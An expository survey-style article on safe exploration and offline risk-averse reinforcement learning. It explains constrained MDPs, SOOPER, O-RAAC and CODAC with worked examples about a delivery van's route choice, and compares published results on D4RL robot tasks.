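A van can crash in simulation without hurting anyone. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes training before deployment from training during operation, and only the second requires safe exploration. The paper defines a feasible zone as a set of states and actions from which some policy can keep satisfying the constraints indefinitely. Existing methods can find the largest such zone in a simulator, where the agent is free to cross the boundary, but finding it in the real world is much harder.

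Risk-averse training needs a simulator that gets rare events roughly right. If the simulator gives the fast road a crash probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, the road's simulated CVaR at level 0.1 is 75, so the agent picks it over the slow road, whose CVaR is 60. The fast road's true CVaR is −150. The dual form's guarantee on the mean still holds, since the true mean is 75, but it does not cover the tail.

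Researchers often train a policy across many varied simulators so that it can cope with differences between simulation and reality. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this robustness may not be enough when mistakes can damage a robot or injure people. The policy may then need further training on the real machine, which brings back the problem of safe exploration.

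The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes one way to limit this risk, developed by Josifovski and colleagues in 2025. Their method trains a policy in varied simulations, then uses safe reinforcement learning to adapt it on a robot while penalising changes to the policy's most important parameters. The robot adapted with less forgetting and kept average costs under control, though only in the conditions they tested.

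### Constraining exploration

Another approach gives the agent a separate cost for unsafe events and limits how much of it a policy may incur. This is a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode, and $d$ is the budget. For safety during training, every policy the agent runs must satisfy the constraint, not just the final one.

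A limit on expected cost does not limit tail risk. If each crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.05 per trip, the van may take the fast road every time and crash on 5% of its trips. *Who Improves the Robot?* points out that such limits can allow individual violations and are only as meaningful as the cost they measure.

The agent also has to judge whether a policy is safe before running it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many plausible models of the environment and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. Suppose five models of the fast road give crash probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%. Their average, 5%, would satisfy a budget of 6%, but the method rejects the road because one model gives 12%. As data accumulate, the algorithm discards implausible predictions and allows more policies.

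The algorithm also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states and actions, so that the agent does not stay where it has nothing left to learn. It stops when no safe policy can meet this requirement. In two simulated balancing tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training and reached nearly optimal performance. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks.

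Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs stays within the expected-cost budget. The proof requires a prior model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. They say that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because there would be no way to certify even the agent's first policy as safe. The guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting point through a continuous series of safe ones. If the best policy lies beyond an unsafe gap, the agent may never find it.

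Constraints can slow learning as well. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on ATACOM, a method that restricts a robot to movements compatible with its constraints and has worked for fine-tuning on a real air-hockey robot. This restriction hampers exploration, especially in the first training epochs. Other systems use a safety shield, which blocks hazardous actions. According to *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these systems often need special hardware or complex coordination between robots. That paper instead uses simple geometric rules, which someone has to write for each task.

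### Starting from a cautious policy

Offline data can provide the prior knowledge that safe exploration needs. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy learned from records or a simulator and let the agent improve on it in the real environment. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps the cautious policy as a fallback.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10, a van that has incurred a cost of 4 cannot take a fast turn whose estimated future cost is 7. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the agent switches earlier where uncertainty is higher.

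The agent plans new behaviour inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. This encourages the agent to find better behaviour that does not trigger the cautious policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will make the cost estimates less pessimistic.

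Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a simulated navigation task, using 2 million recorded transitions to train the cautious policy. SOOPER improved on that policy while satisfying the constraint, and outperformed the other methods they tested. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy learned in a simulator. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the starting policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

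Vignola and colleagues ran a similar experiment that started from real driving records. Over three runs, their car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a car could stay within the limit and still hit something.

These results are encouraging for real hardware, but the two teams share members and both used small race cars. Both used ensembles of neural networks on the cars, with no guarantee that the ensembles' uncertainty estimates are as accurate as the proofs require. Both algorithms maximise the average return under a limit on the average cost instead of optimising CVaR, and both need someone to reset the car between episodes.

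Wendl and colleagues' safety proof also requires the initial policy to be safe under every plausible model of the environment. Records of safe driving may contain too few crashes to establish that. *Who Improves the Robot?* concludes that physical exploration must pause if no available trial leaves a safe way to continue. The agent can still learn from existing records, but it must then find a risk-averse policy without testing any of its choices.

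## O-RAAC, the first offline risk-averse actor-critic

Armengol Urpí and colleagues designed O-RAAC, the Offline Risk-Averse Actor-Critic, which they present as the first algorithm to learn a risk-averse policy entirely from a fixed dataset. A distributional critic predicts an action's possible returns, an actor learns to choose actions whose worst returns are as high as possible, and a model of the behaviour policy keeps the actor near actions that the dataset contains. O-RAAC did well in its original tests but much worse in later tests by other researchers, probably partly because of how it uses the behaviour model.

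### Training the critic

Most risk measures have no simple step-by-step learning rule like the one an ordinary critic uses for mean returns, so O-RAAC learns the whole distribution of returns and computes the risk from it.

The critic is a neural network $q_w(s,a;\tau)$ with weights $w$. It takes a state, an action and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and estimates the $\tau$-quantile of the return. Dabney and co-workers introduced this design, called an implicit quantile network, in 2018 for Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Armengol Urpí and colleagues made the action an input so that the critic can also handle continuous actions, such as steering angles.

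For each recorded transition, the algorithm draws two random levels, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and computes the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\,q_{w'}(s',a';\tau')-q_w(s,a;\tau)$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take in $s'$, and $w'$ is a slowly updated copy of the weights, which keeps the target from jumping with every update. A quantile at a random level is a random draw from the distribution, so the first two terms together are one sample of the return. The error $\delta$ is the gap between this sample and the predicted quantile. The critic's loss, the quantile Huber loss, treats positive and negative gaps differently:

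$$\mathcal{L}_\kappa(\delta;\tau)=\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}\right|\cdot\begin{cases}\delta^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |\delta|\le\kappa\\ |\delta|-\kappa/2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The factor in front is $\tau$ when the sample lies above the prediction and $1-\tau$ when it lies below. Suppose the critic is learning the return of the van's fast road, which is 100 with probability 0.95 and −400 with probability 0.05, and currently predicts 0 at level 0.03. Good trips pull this prediction up with a force of $0.95\times0.03=0.0285$. Crashes pull it down with a force of $0.05\times0.97=0.0485$, so it falls to nearly −400. At level 0.1, the upward force is 0.095 and the downward force is 0.045, so the prediction rises to about 100. With enough updates, the critic predicts −400 at levels below 0.05 and 100 at levels above it, which is the correct distribution.

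The part in the large brace is the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to $\kappa$ and linear beyond. With a purely linear loss, the gradient would not shrink with the error, so the prediction would keep jumping across the quantile. The squared part shifts the result slightly, by less than $\kappa$ in the van example.

O-RAAC averages the loss over 32 values of $\tau$ and 32 of $\tau'$, so each transition supplies 1,024 errors. Unlike the CVaR policy gradient, O-RAAC learns as much from good episodes as from bad ones.

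### Training the actor

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling levels from that range:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_w(s,a;\tau_k),\qquad \tau_k\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,\alpha)$$

Armengol Urpí and colleagues use eight levels between 0 and 0.1. On the fast road, about half of these fall below 0.05, and the estimate averages −150, the correct CVaR. The critic is a differentiable function of the action, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the action would change the estimate and adjust the actor to raise it. Because the algorithm uses the critic's prediction instead of trying the action, the critic's errors carry over to the actor.

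Changing the distribution of levels changes the risk measure. For example, levels from the whole range between 0 and 1 give the mean, which makes O-RAAC risk-neutral. Whatever the measure, O-RAAC optimizes the step-wise risk, not the risk of the whole episode.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues prefer a deterministic actor because extra randomness works against risk aversion, and offline training involves no exploration that would benefit from it. They also worry that a fully deterministic policy would overfit a fixed dataset, so all of the policy's randomness comes from the behaviour model.

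### Staying near the recorded actions

The critic and actor would be enough if the agent could go on collecting data. Offline, O-RAAC also has to guard against inflated estimates for unfamiliar actions, so it lets the actor only adjust an action that the behaviour policy might plausibly have taken:

$$a=b+\lambda\,\xi_\theta(s,b)$$

The behaviour model generates an action $b$, and the actor $\xi_\theta$ adds a correction scaled by $\lambda$. The actor's output lies between −1 and 1 in each dimension, so the correction is at most $\lambda$ in each dimension. The same rule produces $a'$ in the critic's training target, so the critic mostly evaluates actions close to recorded ones.

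The behaviour model is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a recorded state and action into a normal distribution over short codes, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The decoder $D$ takes the state and a code $z$ from this distribution and tries to reproduce the action. Training minimises

$$\big(a-D(s,z)\big)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

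The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard normal distribution. Keeping these distributions close matters because the policy has no recorded action to encode at deployment, so it draws a code from the standard normal distribution and decodes it.

A simpler imitation model could fail when the data contain several good actions for the same situation. Suppose half the drivers avoided an obstacle with a steering value of −0.3 and half with 0.3. A network that predicts one action by least squares would learn the average, 0, and drive into the obstacle. A VAE can assign different codes to the two manoeuvres and reproduce either.

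The idea of perturbing a VAE's actions comes from batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a risk-neutral offline algorithm from 2019. Moghimi and Ku describe O-RAAC as BCQ with a distributional critic and a risk-sensitive choice of actions.

$\lambda$ needs careful tuning because a value near 0 makes the policy imitate the behaviour policy, including its risks, while a value near 1 brings back the overestimation. Armengol Urpí and colleagues found that the best value ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, depending on the task. They used 0.5 on one dataset and 0.25 on the other five, where 0.25 was a reasonable compromise but not always the best setting.

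### A toy car with a speed limit

Before using offline data, Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the critic and actor on a problem where the agent could interact with the environment. This version, RAAC, has no behaviour model. The agent drives a simulated car from rest to a point 2.5 units away, choosing an acceleration between −1 and 1 every 0.1 seconds. It loses 10 points at each step and gains 370 for reaching the goal. At each step where its speed is above 1, it also has a 20% chance of losing another 25 points.

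| Agent | CVaR at 0.1 | Mean return | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG | 15.8 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |

D4PG is risk-neutral, and its car accelerated all the way to the goal. RAAC's car stayed below the speed limit, so it never risked a penalty and its mean return equalled its CVaR. It took 33 steps, close to the fastest safe run of about 30, in which the car would accelerate fully to the limit and then hold that speed. RAAC's mean return was about 32 points lower than D4PG's, and its CVaR was about 32 points higher.

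The reward formula does not quite reproduce these published scores. Without discounting, the step counts in the table give means of 40 for RAAC and 65 for D4PG. The match is much better if each count includes the starting position, which carries no penalty.

WCPG (Worst Cases Policy Gradients) aims for a high CVaR but assumes that returns follow a normal distribution. Armengol Urpí and colleagues say that this assumption led it to underestimate the variance of the fast policy. WCPG's variance estimate was probably much too low. The shape of the distribution can't be the main problem, because a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance would give the fast policy a CVaR below 20, far short of 48.

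### Offline tests with random penalties

The offline tests used D4RL, a public collection of datasets that includes recordings of simulated robots. Armengol Urpí and colleagues chose the two-legged Half-Cheetah and Walker2D and the one-legged Hopper. The "expert" datasets come from a fully trained agent and the "medium" ones from an agent that earns half the expert's return, according to Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

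The original tasks are deterministic, which leaves little risk to avoid. Armengol Urpí and colleagues therefore added random penalties for behaviour that might damage a real robot:

| Robot | Risky behaviour | Penalty, with a 10% chance per step | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Speed above 4 (medium) or 10 (expert) | 70 | 200 steps |
| Walker2D | Body tilt beyond 0.5 | 30 | 500 steps |
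| Hopper | Body tilt beyond 0.1 | 50 | 500 steps |

If Walker2D or Hopper tilts to more than twice its threshold, it falls and the episode ends.

The penalties are more frequent and less severe than the rare catastrophes they are supposed to represent. A Half-Cheetah that exceeds the speed limit for 100 steps incurs ten penalties on average and keeps running. In the worst tenth of such episodes, it incurs about fifteen. A dataset with 100,000 speeding steps would contain about 10,000 penalties, which is plenty for a critic to learn from. The tests therefore give little evidence about how O-RAAC would handle a disaster that appears in the data only once or twice.

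The main results are below, with CVaR at level 0.1 before the slash and the mean return after it.

| Method | Half-Cheetah medium | Half-Cheetah expert | Walker2D medium | Walker2D expert | Hopper medium | Hopper expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC, trained at 0.1 | 214 / 331 | 595 / 1,180 | 751 / 1,282 | 1,172 / 2,006 | 1,416 / 1,482 | 980 / 1,385 |
| O-RAAC, trained at 0.25 | 252 / 317 | 695 / 1,185 | 497 / 1,257 | 670 / 1,758 | 1,108 / 1,337 | 730 / 1,304 |
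| O-D4PG (risk-neutral) | 66 / 341 | 556 / 1,010 | 31 / 308 | 773 / 1,870 | 1,008 / 1,098 | 606 / 783 |
| BEAR (risk-neutral) | 15 / 312 | 44 / 557 | 517 / 1,318 | 1,017 / 1,783 | 1,252 / 1,575 | 852 / 1,180 |
| Behaviour model alone | 10 / 354 | 260 / 754 | −84 / 425 | 345 / 1,217 | 727 / 1,081 | 774 / 1,116 |
| O-RAAC without the behaviour model | −55 / −52 | 3 / 30 | 55 / 92 | 54 / 83 | 71 / 113 | 474 / 475 |
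| Behaviour policy | 9 / 344 | 100 / 727 | −56 / 727 | 1,028 / 1,894 | 674 / 1,068 | 827 / 1,211 |

O-D4PG is O-RAAC's risk-neutral counterpart. It uses the same kind of critic and behaviour model but optimises the mean. On Half-Cheetah medium, their means differed by only 10 points, but O-RAAC's CVaR was 214 and O-D4PG's was 66, so training for the tail made a large difference there. The behaviour model on its own scored 10, close to the behaviour policy's 9, so it seems to have imitated that policy well.

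Without the behaviour model, the CVaR on the same dataset was −55 and the mean was −52. Scores this close together suggest that the robot incurred almost no random penalties, probably because it hardly ran. It failed to learn the task, and its low scores had little to do with risk. This is strong evidence that offline training needs some protection against unfamiliar actions, even when the objective is risk-averse.

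On both Half-Cheetah datasets, training at level 0.25 gave a higher CVaR at level 0.1 than training at level 0.1 did. The results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 rather than 191 on the expert data. A wider range of quantiles may give the actor a steadier signal. Ma and colleagues likewise suspect that noisy CVaR estimates make training unstable. The step-wise objective also differs from the episode's CVaR, so training at the level used for evaluation need not give the best score. On the Walker2D and Hopper datasets, however, training at 0.1 was clearly better.

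O-RAAC's lead on the expert dataset, 595 against 556, is very small compared with the variation between runs. If the published standard deviations were calculated across the five runs, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 145. Armengol Urpí and colleagues point out that most of the expert data lies above the speed limit, where the penalties lower the average return as well as the tail. A risk-neutral agent therefore also benefits from slowing down.

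Armengol Urpí and colleagues used the simulator to choose the final policy, so this step was not offline either. During training, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 20 episodes and kept the version with the best CVaR, which they then scored on 100 episodes. A hospital with only its records could train O-RAAC but could not choose a policy this way.

### Risk aversion and the average return

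Armengol Urpí and colleagues also claim that risk-averse training can improve the average return under distribution shift. They rely on the dual form of CVaR, which implies that a policy with a high CVaR keeps a good average return if bad outcomes are somewhat more common than expected.

This argument does not help when the critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions are wrong, which is the main danger in offline learning. CVaR is also only a lower bound on the mean, so a policy with a higher CVaR can still have a lower mean. The toy car's mean fell from 79.8 to 48.0 when the agent became risk-averse.

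The offline results seem more favorable to the claim. O-RAAC had a higher mean than O-D4PG on five of the six datasets, although BEAR, another risk-neutral offline algorithm, had higher means than O-RAAC on Walker2D medium and Hopper medium. Armengol Urpí and colleagues looked more closely at Hopper expert and found that both O-RAAC and O-D4PG moved away from the tilt common in the data, but O-D4PG overshot to the opposite side, where the data were too sparse for good estimates.

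Much of O-RAAC's advantage came from staying upright for longer. On Hopper medium, its episodes lasted 499 steps on average, compared with 359 for O-D4PG. Dividing each mean return by the mean duration gives about 3.0 points per step for O-RAAC and 3.1 for O-D4PG. On Hopper expert the figures are 2.8 and 2.9, and on Walker2D expert both are 4.6. Walker2D medium was the only dataset on which O-RAAC also scored much more per step, 3.2 against 1.2.

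Armengol Urpí and colleagues acknowledge the effect of longer episodes but argue that it is not the only one. They note that on Walker2D expert, BEAR had longer episodes than O-RAAC but earned less reward. But BEAR differs from O-RAAC in more than how it handles risk, so O-D4PG is the better comparison.

Staying upright is a benefit, but the penalties make it likely because they start at half the tilt at which the robot falls. A policy that avoids them therefore also avoids falling. On Half-Cheetah, where episodes don't end early, the results are mixed. O-RAAC's mean was 10 points lower than O-D4PG's on the medium data and 170 points higher on the expert data, where the difference is about twice its standard error.

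Another test comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained one version of CODAC, a later offline algorithm, for the mean and another for CVaR. The CVaR version had the higher mean on four of six datasets with the same kind of penalties. On Walker2D medium, however, its mean was 1,121, compared with 1,537 for the risk-neutral version.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* includes a task in which taking risks clearly raises the average return. The agent has to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, at a fluctuating rate. TD3+BC, a risk-neutral algorithm, had an average of 100.4 and a CVaR of 27.0, while CODAC, trained for CVaR, had an average of 74.0 and a CVaR of 67.6. So risk aversion can raise the average when the risky behaviour does worse on average anyway, but it lowers the average when the risky behaviour does better, as the fast road does for the van.

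### How O-RAAC fared in later tests

Other researchers still use the D4RL tasks with random penalties, but O-RAAC's original scores are now mainly of historical interest. When Ma and colleagues reran O-RAAC, they measured a CVaR of 91 on Half-Cheetah medium and 768 on Hopper medium, compared with 214 and 1,416 in the original paper. The original scores came from the best version in each run, which may explain part of the gap.

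Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, criticise the way O-RAAC perturbs recorded actions. If a driver steered around an obstacle at 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the actor can change the steering to 0.05. That is almost straight ahead, which no driver in the records tried. A small correction keeps the action within the data only if the original action was further from the edge of the data than the size of the correction.

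Fukazawa and colleagues measured how often O-RAAC chooses actions unlike those in the data. They counted an action as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest recorded action in a similar state was more than three times the median. On datasets that combine medium and expert data, 29% of O-RAAC's actions were unfamiliar on Half-Cheetah, 12% on Hopper and 6% on Walker2D. The rates for their own algorithm, RADAC, were about 1%. RADAC trains a single model to imitate the data and raise CVaR at the same time, so no separate correction can push an action away from the data.

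The same team tested a version of O-RAAC that replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, a better imitator that turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps. Its rates of unfamiliar actions were even higher, between 18% and 35%.

Unfamiliar actions are not always harmful. O-RAAC took them most often on Half-Cheetah, yet its CVaR there was 743, fairly close to RADAC's 805. On Hopper, where it took fewer, its CVaR was 375 against RADAC's 801. Fukazawa and colleagues tuned most of the competing methods, but for O-RAAC they mention only that they adopted its original risk objective. Since the best $\lambda$ depends on the task, more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

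The limit on corrections can also prevent the actor from abandoning a bad choice. If half the van's recorded trips took the fast road, the behaviour model will propose that road about half the time, and a small correction to the steering will not turn those proposals into slow-road trips.

Ma and colleagues tested O-RAAC on a navigation task where a direct route crosses a region with a small chance of a large penalty. The dataset contained everything a risk-neutral agent had done during training, including its many poor early attempts. Over 100 test episodes, O-RAAC spent 139 steps in the risky region, compared with 94 for the agent that had collected the data. Its CVaR was also worse, at −64 compared with −50.

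O-RAAC did poorly in every domain in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, including several with random dynamics instead of added penalties. In a simulation of HIV treatment, where the effect of each drug varies at random, its normalised CVaR was 0.5, compared with 53.9 for the best method. The paper suggests that an accurate distributional critic may be hard to learn from a fixed, highly random dataset.

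Ma and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with the policy's actual returns and found that the critic overestimated them. On the ordinary Walker2D medium task, without penalties, the critic predicted 302 and the actual return was 245. On a dataset that mixed good and bad behaviour, it predicted about 770,000 and the actual return was 118. Keeping the actor near recorded actions did not prevent these overestimates, and nothing in O-RAAC's training specifically lowers the estimates for actions absent from the data.

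## CODAC, which lowers the predicted returns of unfamiliar actions

O-RAAC kept its policy near the recorded actions, but its critic still predicted returns well above the real ones. Conservative Offline Distributional Actor-Critic (CODAC), developed by Ma and colleagues, lets the policy choose any action but lowers the predicted returns of actions that are rare in the data. CODAC beat O-RAAC in most of its original tests. However, a version trained to maximise the mean return often had as good a CVaR as the version trained to maximise CVaR, so the lower predictions may matter more than the risk-averse objective.

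### Conservative Q-learning

CODAC builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), a risk-neutral algorithm that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The CQL critic estimates only mean returns, and training minimises

$$\omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

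Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $y$ is the usual training target, $\omega$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions, usually close to the current policy. The first term lowers the values of actions the policy favours, the second raises the values of recorded actions, and the third pulls every value towards its target. If the critic is a simple table, the solution is

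$$Q(s,a)=y-\omega\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the action's share of the records from state $s$.

Suppose 10% of the van's recorded trips took the fast road, but the current policy takes it 90% of the time. With $\omega=5$, the value of the fast road falls from 75 to 35 and the value of the slow road rises from 60 to about 64, so the next update moves the policy back towards the slow road. The penalty shrinks as the policy's choices get closer to those in the data. Here, the two roads have the same value when the van takes the fast road on 37% of its trips.

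The penalty makes the van more careful here only because the recorded drivers were careful. If 90% of them had taken the fast road, the penalty would have favoured that road.

Kumar and colleagues prove that without the second term, and with a large enough $\omega$, every learned value is a lower bound on the true one. Adding the second term removes that guarantee, because the values of common actions can end up too high, like the slow road's 64. The average learned value of the policy's actions is still a lower bound on the true average, and a tighter one, provided that $\mu$ is the policy itself.

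### The same penalty on a whole distribution

CODAC replaces the mean with a return distribution $Z$, and its critic minimises

$$\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[c_0(s,a)\,F^{-1}_{Z(s,a)}(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[W_p(Z,\hat{\mathcal T}Z_k)^p\big]$$

The level $\tau$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The target distribution $\hat{\mathcal T}Z_k$ combines the recorded rewards with the previous estimate. The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ measures how far apart the quantiles of two distributions are. The factor $c_0$ measures how unfamiliar an action is, and Ma and colleagues set it to $\mu/\hat\pi_\beta-1$, as in CQL.

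With $p=2$, a quantile $q$ whose target is $t$ minimises $\omega c_0q+(q-t)^2$, so $q=t-\omega c_0/2$. Every quantile of an action's return therefore shifts by the same amount. For the fast road, $\omega=10$ gives the same shift of 40 as before. The crash return falls from −400 to −440 and the good return from 100 to 60. The mean falls to 35, and the CVaR at level 0.1 falls from −150 to −190.

The average of all the quantiles is the mean, so the penalty term is exactly $\omega c_0$ times the mean return. The distance term spreads the reduction evenly over the quantiles. In this form, CODAC penalises the mean just as CQL does and does not change the shape of the distribution.

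### The lower bound and its assumptions

Ma and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty, every learned quantile is at or below the true one. The first step limits the error from finite data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one update misplaces any quantile by at most

$$\Delta(s,a)=\frac{1}{\zeta}\left(\frac{5N_S\,\ln(4N_SN_A/\delta)}{n(s,a)}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of that action in that state, $N_S$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\zeta$ is the lowest probability density of the return. If the shift $c(s,a)$ exceeds $\Delta(s,a)$ everywhere, each update errs on the low side. These margins accumulate over repeated updates, discounted by $\gamma$ each time, so the final quantiles are too low by at least

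$$\frac{\min_{s,a}\,\{c(s,a)-\Delta(s,a)\}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a margin of 1 at every update makes the final estimates at least 100 too low.

The published theorem also states that the estimates are too low by at most $\max\{c-\Delta\}/(1-\gamma)$. This seems to be a mistake, because if $c$ equalled $\Delta$ everywhere, the limit would be zero and the learned quantiles would have to be exactly right whatever the sample contained. The same reasoning supports a limit with $c+\Delta$ in place of $c-\Delta$.

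CVaR is an average of the lowest quantiles, so if each predicted quantile is a lower bound on the true one, the predicted CVaR is a lower bound too. The same holds for any average of quantiles with non-negative weights, including the mean and every spectral risk measure. It also holds for entropic risk, because lowering every quantile lowers entropic risk. CQL's lower bound on the mean does not bound CVaR, since an action with a mean of at least 70 can still have a CVaR of −150.

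The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a critic that can represent any smooth distribution, and records of every action in each state of the dataset. It also assumes that $c_0$ is positive everywhere and that the return has a density of at least $\zeta$ across its whole range. The van's fast road violates the density condition because no trip has a return between −400 and 100.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound requires a lot of data. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, $\delta=0.05$, and returns span 500 points. The density must integrate to 1, so $\zeta$ is at most 1/500. With 1,000 records per action in each state, $\Delta$ is at least 304. Reducing it to 50 takes about 37,000 records per action in each state.

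Shifting every quantile by the same amount can make the estimated mean far too low. If the data contain twenty fast trips and no crash, the critic predicts 100 at every quantile level. Lowering the prediction to the true crash return of −400 or below takes a shift of at least 500, which puts the estimated mean at −400 or below when the true mean is 75.

Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue for lowering predicted returns more in the tails. They show that the error in a quantile estimate depends on the density of returns around that quantile as well as on the number of records. For a normal distribution, the estimate of the 1% quantile is about three times as uncertain as the estimate of the median. Their algorithm trains ten critics and lowers each quantile in proportion to how much the critics' estimates of it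 differ. It did better than CODAC on a simulated inventory-management task, but this was only one task, and the policy maximised mean return rather than a measure of risk. If the data contain no crashes, the critics may also give similar estimates that leave crashes out, and the algorithm would then lower the quantiles too little.

### The penalty in practice

The working version of CODAC uses the same kind of quantile critic as O-RAAC but a different penalty:

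$$\omega\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\log\sum_a e^{F^{-1}_{Z(s,a)}(\tau)}-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}F^{-1}_{Z(s,a)}(\tau)\Big]$$

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth approximation to the largest prediction, so the penalty mostly lowers the prediction for whichever action looks best at level $\tau$. When actions are continuous, the algorithm can't sum over all of them, so it estimates the sum from random actions and actions drawn from the policy. To save computation, it penalises one randomly chosen level per update.

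This penalty now differs from a penalty on the mean because the action it affects depends on the level. Above 0.05, it lowers the prediction for the van's fast road, which is 100 against the slow road's 60. Below 0.05, the slow road has the higher prediction, so the penalty lowers that one instead. The second term raises the predictions for recorded actions, which can make the fast road's crashes look less severe.

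The theorem does not cover this version, because $c_0$ is negative for actions that are more common in the data than in the policy. Ma and colleagues point out that adding a constant would make $c_0$ positive, but the objective they use in practice does not include one.

In experiments on the Walker2D task with random penalties, CODAC's average predicted CVaR was below the measured value on two datasets. It was 60 against a measured 86 on a mixed-quality dataset, and −128 against a measured 265 on a combination of medium and expert data. The second prediction is much too low. These are also averages over ten starting states, so they don't show that every predicted quantile was a lower bound.

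### Two tasks with a risky region

Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on two navigation tasks in which the agent risks a penalty while inside a circle. In the simpler task, PointMass, a point moves through a unit square towards a goal in one corner. The circle has a radius of 0.3, and each step inside it carries a 10% chance of losing 50 points. This is the task where O-RAAC did worse than the agent that had collected the data. The other task uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and its data also come from a risk-neutral agent's training.

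The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations where the paper reports them. Time at risk is the number of steps inside the circle over 100 test episodes.

| Method | PointMass CVaR at 0.1 | PointMass time at risk | Ant CVaR at 0.1 | Ant time at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, trained for CVaR | −14.7 ± 1.0 | 0 | −687 ± 150 | 348 ± 70 |
| CODAC, trained for the mean | −52.0 ± 12.3 | 108 ± 12 | −847 ± 309 | 936 ± 186 |
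| CQL | −43.4 ± 10.6 | 93 ± 1 | −1,887 ± 236 | 1,854 ± 369 |
| O-RAAC | −64.1 ± 5.1 | 139 ± 16 | −1,247 ± 48 | 1,196 ± 50 |
| Agent that collected the data | −49.9 | 94 | −1,423 | 2,247 |

On PointMass, the two versions of CODAC share the same penalty and differ only in their objective, so the 37-point difference in CVaR is good evidence for the risk-averse objective. The CVaR version never entered the circle, although the agent that collected the data regularly did. The CVaR version also had the better mean, −6.1 against −8.6. The Wang risk measure, which also gives some weight to good outcomes, produced a CVaR of −16.8 and only seven steps in the circle.

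On Ant, the difference in CVaR is only about one standard error. But the CVaR version spent much less time in the circle, a difference of more than six standard errors. CQL often failed to reach the goal, so its poor CVaR there is weak evidence about how it handles risk.

### The penalised robot tasks

The results are less favourable to the CVaR objective on the D4RL robot tasks with random penalties, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues had used for O-RAAC. Ma and colleagues added "mixed" datasets, which contain everything the medium-quality agent did during training. These are the CVaR scores at level 0.1, with standard deviations over five runs:

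| Dataset | CQL | O-RAAC | CODAC, trained for the mean | CODAC, trained for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah medium | −15 ± 14 | 91 ± 42 | −42 ± 17 | −28 ± 60 |
| Half-Cheetah mixed | 12 ± 24 | 119 ± 27 | 149 ± 79 | 239 ± 59 |
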